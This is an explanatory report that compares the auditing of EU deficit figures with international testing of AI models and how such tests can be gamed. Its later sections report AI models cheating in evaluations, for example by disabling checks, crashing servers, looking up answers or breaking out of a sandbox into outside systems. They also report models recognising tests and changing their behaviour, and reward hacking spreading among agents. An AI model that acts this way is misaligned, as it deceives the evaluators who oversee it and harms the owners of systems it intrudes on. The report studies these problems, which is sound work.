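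Rule changes in July allowed Eurostat to examine the sources behind a country's figures, how officials had compiled those figures, and whether the sources covered every public body they should. Regular visits became more frequent, and countries with serious problems could expect deeper inspections.

Eurostat made several such inspections in Greece during 2010. In October it published deficits for the other 26 members but held back the Greek one. Eurostat (2010) explained that it was still checking the public accounts with the Greek statistical office and Court of Auditors. The statistical office, now called ELSTAT, had also changed how it worked under its new head, Andreas Georgiou. ELSTAT (2011) reports that it moved several large entities that could run up debts into the government sector and recalculated quarterly figures from primary sources.

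On 15 November Eurostat published a Greek deficit of 15.4% of GDP and a debt of 126.8%. Agence Europe's *First “reliable” Greek statistics in five years* (2010) reported that a European Commission spokesperson called these the first Greek figures in at least five years to come without caveats. A week later Eurostat judged Greece's data for 2006–2009 to be about as reliable as those of other EU members.

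Reaching this figure took 13 months from the October 2009 reservation, compared with five years for the earlier checks. Access to the accounts was probably the main reason for the difference, but Greece also needed emergency loans from May 2010 and could no longer resist the checks.

### Fines for Valencia and Salzburg

Since December 2011 the EU has been able to fine a euro country up to 0.2% of GDP for misreporting its deficit or debt, either on purpose or through serious negligence. The rule came too late for Greece, but the EU has used it against Spain and Austria, in each case over the accounts of a single region.

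In July 2015 the Council of the EU fined Spain 18.93 million euros because the region of Valencia had left health spending out of its accounts for years. Valencia's own audit office had flagged the unrecorded bills in its annual reports, but the region's accounting department kept sending incomplete data. The investigation found serious negligence. Spain challenged the fine at the EU's Court of Justice and lost in 2017.

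Austria had to pay 26.82 million euros in May 2018 because the state of Salzburg had misreported its debt. Officials in its budget department had borrowed and speculated with public money, and their transactions were missing from the state's accounts. The affair came to light in December 2012. The investigation again found serious negligence.

Both fines were far below the maximum. Spain's economy was worth roughly a trillion euros, so the EU could have fined it about 2 billion. A fine of 19 million will hardly deter a large country that hopes to avoid budget cuts worth billions, but the embarrassment of a public investigation might. In both cases the national government had to answer for a region's mistakes, which gives national governments a reason to check what their regions report.

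The European Court of Auditors noted in 2016 that the EU had never fined a country for the size of its deficit, although it had punished Spain for misreporting one. Punishing only misreporting makes sense if honest figures matter most. It also gives governments less reason to lie, because they are unlikely to be fined for a large deficit.

### What the auditors found

The European Court of Auditors' *Further improvements needed to ensure effective implementation of the excessive deficit procedure* (2016) assessed Eurostat's work in six countries: Cyprus, the Czech Republic, France, Germany, Italy and Malta. The auditors recognized that Eurostat had improved its checks considerably since 2008. They especially valued its visits between 2011 and 2013 to examine the systems that produced the original data. Those visits lasted 3.5 days on average, but in 2014 Eurostat merged them into its standard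 visits, which lasted about two days.

A team of three or four people might have to cover ten topics in that time, and the auditors doubted it could examine them all properly. Eurostat did little direct checking of records on site. It had a good system for rating risks but did not use it to choose what to check during a visit. Countries missed the deadline for about a third of the corrections Eurostat asked for, and the auditors found no case in which a missed deadline affected Eurostat's verdict on the data.

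Between 2008 and 2014 Eurostat issued 12 reservations and amended data ten times, but never for any of the six countries. It had no written criteria for either step. In one case, a French government body received 1.6 billion euros in 2004 for taking on the cost of dismantling nuclear facilities. Eurostat thought France should treat the money as an advance payment for services, but France recorded it in a way that reduced its deficit by 0.1% of GDP. They disagreed for years, and Eurostat never issued a reservation. The amount was small, but without written criteria nobody could tell whether Eurostat would have treated Greece the same way.

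The EU also relies on figures other than the deficit. In 2022 the auditors warned that it was allocating hundreds of billions of euros in pandemic recovery money using national data that Eurostat could not verify, according to Reuters' *EU funds allocated on data that Eurostat cannot verify, auditors say* (2022).

### When statisticians become the target

Georgiou, who had worked at the IMF for two decades, soon faced accusations in Greece that he had inflated the 2009 deficit. His critics, including a former member of the statistical office's board, said the inflated figure had justified harsher austerity. Eurostat consistently defended his figures. Prosecutors charged him in 2013 with causing the state enormous losses. Greek courts dropped and revived the case several times before clearing him for good in 2019.

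But in 2017 a court convicted Georgiou on another charge, breach of duty, and gave him a suspended two-year sentence because he had sent the November 2010 figures to Eurostat without a vote of his board. European statistical standards leave such decisions to the head of the office, since politicians could otherwise influence a deficit figure through the people they appoint to the board. Greece's highest court upheld the conviction in 2018. In March 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that his trial had been unfair because the Greek judges had not explained why they refused to refer a question of EU law to the EU's Court of Justice. That ruling did not itself overturn the conviction.

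A former head of national accounts also sued Georgiou for publicly defending the new figures and criticizing the old ones. In 2017 a civil court found him liable for "simple slander", which in Greek law can cover true statements. The cases probably discouraged other statisticians more than one would expect from the verdicts alone, because Georgiou spent years defending himself even against charges that failed. In 2015 the EU gave heads of statistical offices sole legal authority over methods and over the content and timing of releases.

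A government can also dismiss a statistician. On 1 August 2025 President Trump fired Erika McEntarfer, the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, hours after the bureau published weak job figures and cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. Trump said the numbers were rigged but gave no evidence. The bureau regularly revises its estimates because many employers answer its survey late. William Beach, whom Trump appointed to the same post in his first term, criticized the dismissal and said the commissioner does not produce the numbers.

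Nothing suggests that the job figures were false. But a successor who knows why McEntarfer lost her job has a reason to avoid reporting bad news, and users have more reason to doubt the figures when they are good. Eurostat could inspect the Greek figures and vouch for them, while no outside body has the same right to inspect American ones.

### Four ways to catch a false figure

Investigators have used four main methods to find false statistics. They differ most in what the investigator needs to have.

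| Method | What it can detect | How long it took | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to records | Missing or altered entries, and often who was responsible | Greece: 13 months from the 2009 reservation to a reliable figure | A legal right to see accounts, skilled inspectors and records that exist |
| Independent measurement | A false total, however officials produced it | Argentina: data collection began nine months after the government took over the statistical office | Something outsiders can observe without permission |
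| Accounting identities | Entries that contradict each other | Greece: weeks to notice the 2008 mismatch, about six months to correct the deficit | Two sets of accounts from at least partly separate sources |
| Digit-pattern tests | Unusual patterns in large sets of numbers | Minutes to run, but the best-known study of Greece came out after the inspections | Many figures of widely varying size |

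Of these methods, only access to records can show why a figure is wrong, and it still depends on cooperation. In October 2009 the Greek accounting office told Eurostat that it would need until the end of the year to sort through the treasury's accounts. It finished within days once the new government ordered it to. The corrections of 2004 and 2009 both followed a change of government, so elections may have done as much as the inspectors to expose the false figures. In Valencia, the first warnings came from the region's own auditors.

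Independent measurement, using online prices or satellite images of night lights, doesn't need a government's cooperation. But it misses small errors and can't detect a hospital's unpaid bills.

Accounting identities are easy to check because countries already report the figures. The gap between a government's debt and its deficit is one example, and the Greek mismatch of 2008 is another. A mismatch does not show which side is wrong. In 2016 Eurostat complained of "unprecedented discrepancies" in Greek data because the central bank's accounts did not match those of the statistical office. If officials falsify both sides to match, there is no mismatch to find.

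Digit-pattern tests use Benford's law, which describes how often each digit comes first in many collections of numbers. The expected share of numbers that start with the digit *d* is:

share(*d*) = log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*)

About 30.1% of the numbers should therefore start with 1, but only 4.6% with 9. For example, a budget of 100 million euros that grows at a steady rate has to double before its first digit changes from 1 to 2, but once it reaches 900 million, it needs to grow by only 11% to reach a billion and start with 1 again. It therefore spends much more time starting with 1 than with 9. People who make up numbers tend to spread the first digits too evenly.

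To test a country's data, an investigator counts the first digits and compares them with the expected counts:

χ² = sum of (observed − expected)² / expected, over the digits 1 to 9

Suppose 250 of 1,000 figures start with 1, when the law predicts 301. That digit alone adds 51² / 301, or about 8.6, to the total. If the data follow the law and the figures are independent, the total exceeds 15.5 only 5% of the time.

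*Fact and Fiction in EU-Governmental Economic Data* (Rauch et al., 2011) applied Benford's law to economic data that EU countries had reported to Eurostat. Among the euro countries, Greece's figures deviated most from the law. The result is encouraging, but the Greek figures were already known to be false. It would have been more convincing if the test had singled out Greece before 2004.

The test also raises false alarms. If all 27 EU members reported honestly and their data followed the law, a 5% threshold would still flag one or two of them on average. Honest data also often depart from the law. Deficits that mostly lie between 2% and 4% of GDP will rarely start with a 1, and prices cluster just below round numbers. With hundreds of thousands of figures, even a trivial deviation becomes statistically significant. A suspicious result is therefore a reason to check the records, but on its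 own it is weak evidence of fraud.

Digit tests also miss the kind of misreporting that inspectors found in Athens. The Greek accounting office reported 45 million euros of interest instead of 495 million, and both numbers start with 4. Leaving out a hospital's bills changes a total without anyone inventing a number. AI test results are even less suitable for this method, because success rates lie between 0 and 100% and often come from only a few dozen tasks.

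## How countries test AI models together

No international office checks AI test results the way Eurostat checks the deficit figures that EU governments report. The nearest equivalent is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members run some tests together and write common guidance for other testers. It began in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

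The United States was the first chair of the international AI safety network, according to the American National Standards Institute's notice *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024). In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name and the UK became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

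China, India and the countries of Latin America are not members, and Kenya is the only African member. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) describes how much any worldwide approach would depend on China. But in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), NIST, the American standards agency that houses the US institute, lists countering "authoritarian influence" as one aim of American participation, so China will probably not join soon. Members can download and test many Chinese models themselves, but they have no say in how Chinese authorities test models, and a Chinese result may not mean the same thing as a British one.

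### One model and three institutes

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* explains that the three institutes wanted to learn how to test together, so it did not matter that two of the three benchmarks (sets of test questions) were probably too easy for current models.

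One benchmark, GSM8K, consists of maths word problems for schoolchildren. All three institutes put eight worked examples in the prompt and had the model write out its reasoning, and the American and Singaporean institutes used the same eight examples. The model still scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, compared with 94.8% in the UK's and 96.4% in the US's, so its error rate was almost three times as high in Singapore's test as in the American one.

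The institutes exchanged code and logs to find the cause. The model writes several lines of reasoning before its answer, which a program then has to find in the text. If the program looks in the wrong place, or a token limit cuts the model off, a correct solution counts as wrong. The institutes had handled both steps differently. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. The British and American scores still differed by 1.6 points, with margins of 0.6 and 0.5. If those margins are standard errors, the gap is about as large as chance would plausibly produce.

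The second benchmark, SQuAD 2.0, tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text does not answer. The institutes deliberately wrote different prompts to see how much the prompt affected the score. The UK gave basic instructions and got a score of 73.3. Singapore added four examples and got 77.5. The US had the model reason before answering, spent extra time improving detailed instructions, and got 82.7.

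Each prompt was a reasonable choice, so there was no bug to fix this time. The British and American margins of error were only 0.4 and 0.3 points, but the scores were 9.4 points apart. Such a margin covers chance variation with one particular prompt, but not how much the score would change if another institute had written the prompt.

### Changing the settings of a hacking test

The Network's second exercise, in 2025, dealt with languages, as did part of the third. The rest of the third was about hacking. AISI led the hacking part and ran the tests with the EU's AI Office and Australia. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the results.

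The testers ran two open models, which the paper calls Model E and Model F, on two benchmarks that require a model to find a hidden string. Cybench has 40 professional-level tasks, and Intercode has 79 tasks that turned out to be much easier. The models had ten attempts at each task, up to 2.5 million tokens, and access to a command line and Python. The testers then changed one setting at a time.

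The choice of benchmark mattered most. With the standard prompt, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of attempts on Intercode but only 10.5% on Cybench. An institute that reported "success on hacking tasks" could therefore have published either figure.

Model E's score on Intercode fell to 62.0% and 62.8% with two other prompts, which asked the models to reason in steps. Model F's score fell from 56.5% to 55.6% with one prompt and to 50.8% with the other. A statistical model of all the runs found no significant effect of prompts, but the margins of error were wide. Prompts could still change scores by several points, which would matter for a model close to a threshold.

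Raising the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, from the lowest to the highest setting cut Model E's average score on Intercode by about 39%. The model tried a greater variety of commands, but they helped less. Model F hardly changed, possibly because its other settings already ruled out unlikely words. The paper's list of key findings swaps the two models, but its detailed analysis attributes the drop to Model E.

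Doubling the token limit barely improved results. Model E ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts on Cybench, but it had mostly been repeating itself. Seah and colleagues warn that this finding may not hold for more capable models.

Some failures had little to do with the models. In one Intercode task, the models were told to open "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another task required a file from the internet that the test environment could not reach, and every attempt failed. A keyword search found signs of such problems in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. The scores therefore probably understate what the two models could do, although a more capable model might have found a way around the problems. Testers who remove the faulty tasks will also get different scores from those who keep them.

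Each institute varied different settings, so the exercise measured the effect of settings better than it measured agreement between testers. The institutes also had unequal roles. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) reviewed the published record of all three exercises and found that the institutes that led them also ran the models. Kenya's institute labelled outputs in an earlier exercise and designed tasks for the third, but there is no record of it running a model. Adan and colleagues note that this does not show whether Kenya could have repeated the tests alone.

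The United States did not take part in the third exercise, although the testers used its institute's version of Cybench. The Singaporean and South Korean institutes have since run a smaller joint test of how AI agents leak data in routine office tasks (*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, 2026).

### What the common guidance fixes

The Network completed its first guidance document in July 2026, around a meeting in Seoul. AISI expects such agreement to make evaluations easier to compare, as it explains in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance is for outside evaluators who use existing tests that a program or a language model can grade. It is voluntary and mostly covers how testers should organize and record their work:

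- They define what they want to measure before they start.
- They keep the questions for tuning separate from those for the final result.
- They keep full logs of what the model read and wrote, along with the model version, the company that served it, the code and the settings.
- They number each version of a test so that readers can trace a result back to it.
- They report results with standard errors or another measure of uncertainty.

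These rules are sensible. Logs mattered in the first exercise, because Singapore might never have found its missing 6.3 points without them. The rule about separate questions makes results less precise when a test is small. The suggested split, which the Network calls a rule of thumb, would leave only 8 to 12 Cybench tasks for the final result, so a single task would change the score by at least 8 points.

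Testers still choose the benchmark, the prompts, the temperature, the reasoning effort (how much the model works through a problem before it answers) and the number of attempts. They also decide how to combine the attempts and whether to switch off the model's safeguards. The Network asks them to fit these choices to their purpose and record them. Readers can then find out why two results differ, but the guidance doesn't ensure that results agree.

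The EU sets a tolerance for such differences in its consumer price index, but the Network has not set one. All three institutes could have followed the Network's guidance on SQuAD and still published scores 9.4 points apart.

### Three scores from the same attempts

The freedom to combine attempts can change a verdict even if two institutes run exactly the same test. Suppose a model solves a hacking task in 30% of independent attempts, and a government has set a threshold of 50%. The Network mentions three ways to combine attempts, and they give very different scores:

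| Scoring rule | Calculation | Score | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least three of five attempts succeed | 10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ | 16% | No |
| Average over all attempts | 0.3 | 30% | No |
| At least one of five attempts succeeds | 1 − 0.7⁵ | 83% | Yes |

If a model succeeds on 30% of attempts and the threshold is 50%, an institute that reports the average will clear the model, while one that counts any success in five attempts will flag it. Both have followed the guidance if they explain their choice. Even two attempts would be enough to cross the threshold, because the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7², or 51%. With five attempts, a model needs a success rate of only about 13% per attempt to reach 50%.

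A government worried about misuse has good reason to count even one success in five attempts, while a company that wants to use the model to test its own security cares more about how often the model succeeds. Because both rules are reasonable, the government in the example should have set the scoring rule and the number of attempts along with the threshold.

A reader cannot convert one kind of score into another without the results for each task. Suppose one model always solves three of ten tasks and never solves the other seven, while a second model solves each of the ten tasks in 30% of attempts. Both average 30%. If a task counts as solved when at least one of five attempts succeeds, the first model still scores 30%, but the second can expect about 83%.

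The rule for scoring repeated attempts matters because models often solve a task in some attempts and fail it in others. Seah and colleagues found that Model F had such mixed results over ten attempts on 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks, and Model E on 39. All of these tasks would count as solved under a rule that requires only one success in ten.

Publishing the number of successes for each task would let readers apply whichever scoring rule they need. But institutes have reasons to keep some details secret. Canada's institute has argued for as much openness as possible while withholding sensitive material, such as data from hacking and weapons tests. A table of successes by task number, without the tasks, would reveal much less and still let readers recalculate the score.

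### The tests it leaves out

The guidance does not cover tests of AI agents, although the Network thinks many of the same practices apply to them. It also leaves out:

- attempts to break through a model's safeguards, known as red-teaming
- tests of a model's tendencies
- assessments that need an expert to judge the model's work
- uplift studies, which measure whether people do a task better with a model than with, say, an internet search

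These exclusions cover much of the evidence that governments and companies now use, including AISI's hacking tests and Gray Swan's figures on cheating and safeguards. The guidance suits a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge much better than an attempt to break into a simulated company network.

The Network also has no common advice on interpreting results, including where to set a threshold or when a score has crossed it. It plans to work on agents next, which is a sensible priority because testing them involves additional choices about tools and test environments. Those choices can cause errors of their own, as happened with the misnamed file.

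### The American draft and the EU code

Much of the guidance builds on an American document, NIST AI 800-2. NIST released an initial draft in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March, according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The Network was still citing that draft in July, and no final version appears to be public. The Network drew on the draft for three principles of test design: results should be comparable, conditions should be realistic, and costs should stay under control.

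The American draft is broader, since it includes agents and has a section on analyzing and reporting results, while the Network goes into more detail on elicitation for outside evaluators. Neither document is binding. NIST has said that the Network's early consensus reflects many of the American institute's efforts. As with economic statistics, the countries with the most expertise have the most influence on the common rules.

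NIST has also started to fill some of the gaps. In February 2026, it published AI 800-3, which uses results from 22 models to compare ways of calculating uncertainty. The report found that a more elaborate statistical method often gives more precise estimates than current techniques. Two institutes could therefore report the same score with different margins of error, and the Network does not tell them which method to use. In November 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* ("SI" stands for super intelligence) announced a draft on uplift studies, which is open for comment until February 2027.

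The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out three qualities that developers' safety evaluations must have. Internal validity means that a result reflects the model and not a fault in the test, such as the wrong file name in Intercode. External validity means that the result holds outside the test. Reproducibility means that someone else can repeat the test and get a consistent result.

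A test can be reproducible without being comparable to other tests. If the three institutes published their SQuAD prompts and settings, anyone could reproduce the scores of 73.3, 77.5 and 82.7, but the scores for the same model would still differ. Neither the code's goal for developers nor the Network's way of working for testers specifies the prompt or the scoring rule, so a developer could satisfy both and still choose the setup that makes its model look safest.

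### Common guidance, loose rules

In DeRock and Mügge's terms, current practice is harmonized because members share a standard, and it lets each country choose tests that suit it, but it is not prescriptive. They expect this combination to produce mock comparability, and the scoring example shows how that could happen without any dishonesty. Whether countries use their freedom to make tests more relevant, especially to their languages, is a separate question.

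The joint exercises were stricter than the guidance. In the hacking tests, the institutes started from the same tasks and settings, which comes close to harmonizing methods. This worked because a few institutes met regularly or divided up one project, and both models were open. Doing the same for every new model would be much harder, particularly if the developer keeps the model on its own servers.

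Some rules could become stricter without making tests less relevant to any country. A hacking task is much the same in Nairobi and Paris, so there is little reason not to require five attempts and publication of both the average and the share of tasks solved at least once. Prompts are harder to standardize, because a prompt has to suit the model as well as the country. Model E beat Model F on Intercode by 11 points with the standard prompt, but by 6.4 and 12 points with the two alternatives. Any prompt the Network made compulsory could favour some developers' models over others.

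ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes an August draft from NIST that helps organizations build their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. A hospital or ministry may learn more about its own risks from an evaluation it builds itself, but the results will be harder to compare.

In *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (2026), AISI reports that the Network's members see report templates as an effective way to make tests transparent and repeatable. At their December 2025 meeting in San Diego, however, participants could not agree on how flexible those templates should be.

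## How AI evaluation results can be gamed

Loose rules do more harm when the people applying them want a particular result, as they often do in AI testing. A developer wants high scores on tests whose results its customers read, but low scores on tests of dangerous abilities, where a high score could delay a release. A government may want its own companies to do well and a rival's to do badly. Statisticians know this kind of pressure from finance ministries. In AI testing, the model may also reach a score without doing the task, or behave differently because it recognizes the test, and statisticians have less experience with these problems.

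### Training on the test

A test is contaminated if its questions or answers were in a model's training data. The model can then reproduce answers from memory, so its score no longer shows whether it could solve a new problem of the same kind. This often happens by accident, because developers train models on text from the internet, which includes many tests. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco) notes that OpenAI disclosed in its GPT-4 report that several standard tests had got into the training data.

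In a more recent case, the security company Endor Labs tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 200 security-related coding tasks and confirmed cheating on 38 of them. Almost always, the model had remembered a fix that the software's maintainers had published. Endor Labs had tightened its instructions to prevent cheating, but instructions can't remove a published fix from a model's training data. The cheating made the model's raw score too high, but the model also lost points by running out of time more often than any other Endor Labs had tested, which may have made the score too low.

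Argentina's officials could have gained a similar advantage by finding out which shops the price index covered. But they would have had to hold down those shops' prices on purpose, while a developer can contaminate a test without knowing it.

Contamination makes a model look more dangerous in a hacking test, so a developer trying to stay below a risk threshold gains nothing from it. Developers have more reason to game tests of safeguards, where they could train a model to refuse the requests in the test but still answer similar ones.

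### Choosing the version and the result

The best-known case of selective submission comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues found that a few large companies could test many private versions of a model there and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025.

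A company that tests several versions of a model and reports only the highest score tends to overstate the model's quality, even if all the versions are equally good. Each score is the version's true quality plus some random error, and the highest score tends to be one that the error raised. With 27 equally good versions and normally distributed errors, the top score will on average be about two standard errors too high. If the standard error is 5 points, the company gains about 10 points without improving anything.

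Meta had also entered a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation, which differed from the one it released. The leaderboard's operators tightened their rules that month, though they disputed parts of the study. Gray Swan, by contrast, tests each new release and publishes every result, so a company cannot withdraw a bad one. But most public safety data still come from developers' own evaluations, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report.

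Outside evaluators often need the developer's consent to publish. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced models, drafted a summary of its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve a post about the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model. METR (2026) understood that review to be about confidential information and did not change its conclusions, but it acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR disclosed these terms itself, and neither case shows a developer suppressing a bad result.

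A developer can keep making new versions of a model until one scores well. A statistical office that can choose among seven ways to value foreign investment also has some freedom to report a convenient figure, but it has only one economy to measure. And EU members must report their deficits twice a year, even if the figures are embarrassing.

### Testing badly on purpose

A developer that wants a low score can use a poor prompt, a low token limit or too few attempts. Outsiders cannot distinguish this from careless testing.

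For its own hacking tests, AISI has switched off developers' cyber filters and given models access to the open internet, because a capable human attacker would have that access too. The filters alone can determine the result. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of questions on biology and cybersecurity. A tester who counted refusals as failures would conclude that the model could do almost nothing in these fields. Yet Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the next version, Fable 5.1, as the same model as Mythos 5.1 with stricter safeguards, and rates their hacking abilities as the strongest of any model the company had released.

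Clear evidence that a developer has deliberately tested badly to stay below a threshold is hard to find. OpenAI's conclusion that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity is some evidence against this practice, since that conclusion slowed the model's release. But a developer that did test badly on purpose would have no reason to publish the evidence, so the lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring.

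Governments sometimes benefit from low economic figures too. An EU country that wants to pay less into the EU budget could be tempted not to look hard for undeclared businesses, but those businesses still leave traces in household surveys. By contrast, if nobody elicits a model's ability to hack, there may be no trace of it until someone uses it.

### Lenient and harsh governments

A government institute could use the same methods on models built by others. Suppose it gives a domestic model one attempt at each hacking task and a foreign model five, and counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. If both models succeed in 30% of independent attempts, the domestic one will score 30% and the foreign one 83%. On a test of dangerous abilities, the foreign model might therefore cross the threshold while the domestic one stays below it.

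There is little evidence that any government has gamed evaluations in this way, although the motive is clear. In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were weaker and less secure than American ones. US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said the report showed that American AI dominates. His statement gives Chinese developers a reason to ask who chose the test settings, though it doesn't mean the measurements were wrong.

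A second institute can help answer that question. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which found that the model trailed the leading closed American models in hacking. A joint finding is more credible than an American result alone, though the two governments are close allies.

Evaluation choices made in good faith can also favour one country. The best open models are mostly Chinese and the best closed ones American, so AISI's lack of special elicitation for open models could look like national bias.

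Eurostat faced a similar difficulty when, without written criteria, it issued reservations about Greek data but not about a disputed French payment. The comparison is limited because Eurostat was judging its own members under rules they had all accepted, whereas an American institute that tests a Chinese model is judging a competitor's product under rules China did not help write.

### Models that cheat

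Many safety tests now use AI agents, models that can take actions with tools such as a command line. NIST defines cheating in such a test as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it works. The definition does not require an intention to deceive. A model can cheat by finding the answer somewhere it should not look, or by satisfying the automatic grader without doing the intended task.

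CAISI used an AI tool to search its old test logs for cheating. On Cybench, the hacking test from the joint exercise, models succeeded by looking up answers online in at least 0.3% of logs. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, they succeeded by finding the solution in newer versions of the code in 0.1% of logs and by disabling the checks in 0.2%. On an internal hacking test, they succeeded in 4.8% of logs by crashing a server instead of exploiting the intended security flaw.

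All these figures are lower bounds, and rare cheating is easy to miss. If cheating appears in 0.3% of logs, a tester who reads 100 of them at random has about a 74% chance (0.997^100) of finding none. NIST therefore recommends AI tools that can search all the logs.

Newer models tried to cheat more often in a test by Britain's AISI, though the figures are not directly comparable because AISI counted attempts as well as successes. The test covered five models with 475 runs each, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). All five tried to cheat. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of its runs, or about 67 of 475, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

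AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a task that the testers had accidentally made impossible. A model attempting the task ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test systems, which set off a security alert. When AISI asked models about their cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time, and they often had not mentioned it in their written reasoning. AISI reviews the logs by hand and believes that no undetected cheating has inflated its published results. It found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more, which suggests that a developer's training methods strongly affect how much a model cheats.

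The same month, according to InternetUA, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Internet access makes a hacking test more realistic, but it also lets a model search for the answers or attack someone else's systems.

Gray Swan's test covers more ordinary work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 11 environments, with each variant run five times. In one, an agent had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using. In the December 2026 results, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

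However, a cheating rate depends heavily on the tasks. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1% in Gray Swan's test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an unfinished benchmark on which Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. Two governments that each relied on a different one of these tests would reach different conclusions about whether Opus 5.5 cheats more than Fable 5.2.

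Testers also have to decide what to do with the runs in which a model cheated. METR had to make that choice for GPT-5.6 Sol, which it caught cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a software task can be, in hours of human work, for the model to succeed half the time. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating:

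| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR considered none of these figures robust. Two institutes with identical logs could honestly report different results, one 11 hours and the other more than 270, depending on how they scored the cheating. METR still concluded that the model was below OpenAI's critical threshold for self-improvement, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test results. Those other results came from OpenAI, so the cheating left METR more dependent on the company it was checking.

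When agents work in teams, an evaluation result can depend on what one agent happens to try first. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six models and about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so in 94% of cases after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated. On a new problem, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

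Finance ministries have also met targets without doing what the targets were meant to require, as France did with France Télécom's pension payment. But a ministry needs lawyers, a willing partner and usually months to arrange such a deal, while a model can find a loophole during a test. However, AI testers can keep a complete record of what the model did, whereas Eurostat had no such record of what officials did in Athens.

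### Models that recognize a test

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected emissions tests and changed how the car ran during them. Gasser and colleagues use this case to explain how a developer could make an AI model behave differently in tests. They add that a model could also learn to do this without anyone intending it.

Economic statistics have no close counterpart to an AI model that detects an evaluation and changes its behavior. People do react to official figures, as governments did to the EU's deficit limit, and a shopkeeper could change a price for a price collector's visit. But these changes come from people's decisions, since prices and GDP cannot detect that they are being measured.

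Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly tell tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. In June 2026 Anthropic found that its model Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. The model's internal activity also appeared largely to distinguish tests from real use, but Anthropic had so far seen only modest effects on behaviour.

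By November there were stronger signs that models recognise tests. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated tests of its behaviour, and a second model rated each transcript from 1 to 10. A rating of 6 or more meant that recognition of the test was connected to a real choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached that level, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. This doesn't mean that 43% of the results were wrong. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much recognition changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

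Other researchers have tried to measure the effect by changing whether a model seems to believe it is being tested. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which researchers removed passages about being tested from a model's reasoning. Covert behaviour, meaning actions the model hides from its user, then increased. It decreased when they inserted such passages into other reasoning. Similarly, Ivanov quotes an Anthropic system card reporting that misaligned behaviour rose moderately when Anthropic suppressed one internal signal linked to testing. These experiments are better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the model's apparent belief about the test without changing the task. However, artificial changes to a model's reasoning or internal activity may also have other effects.

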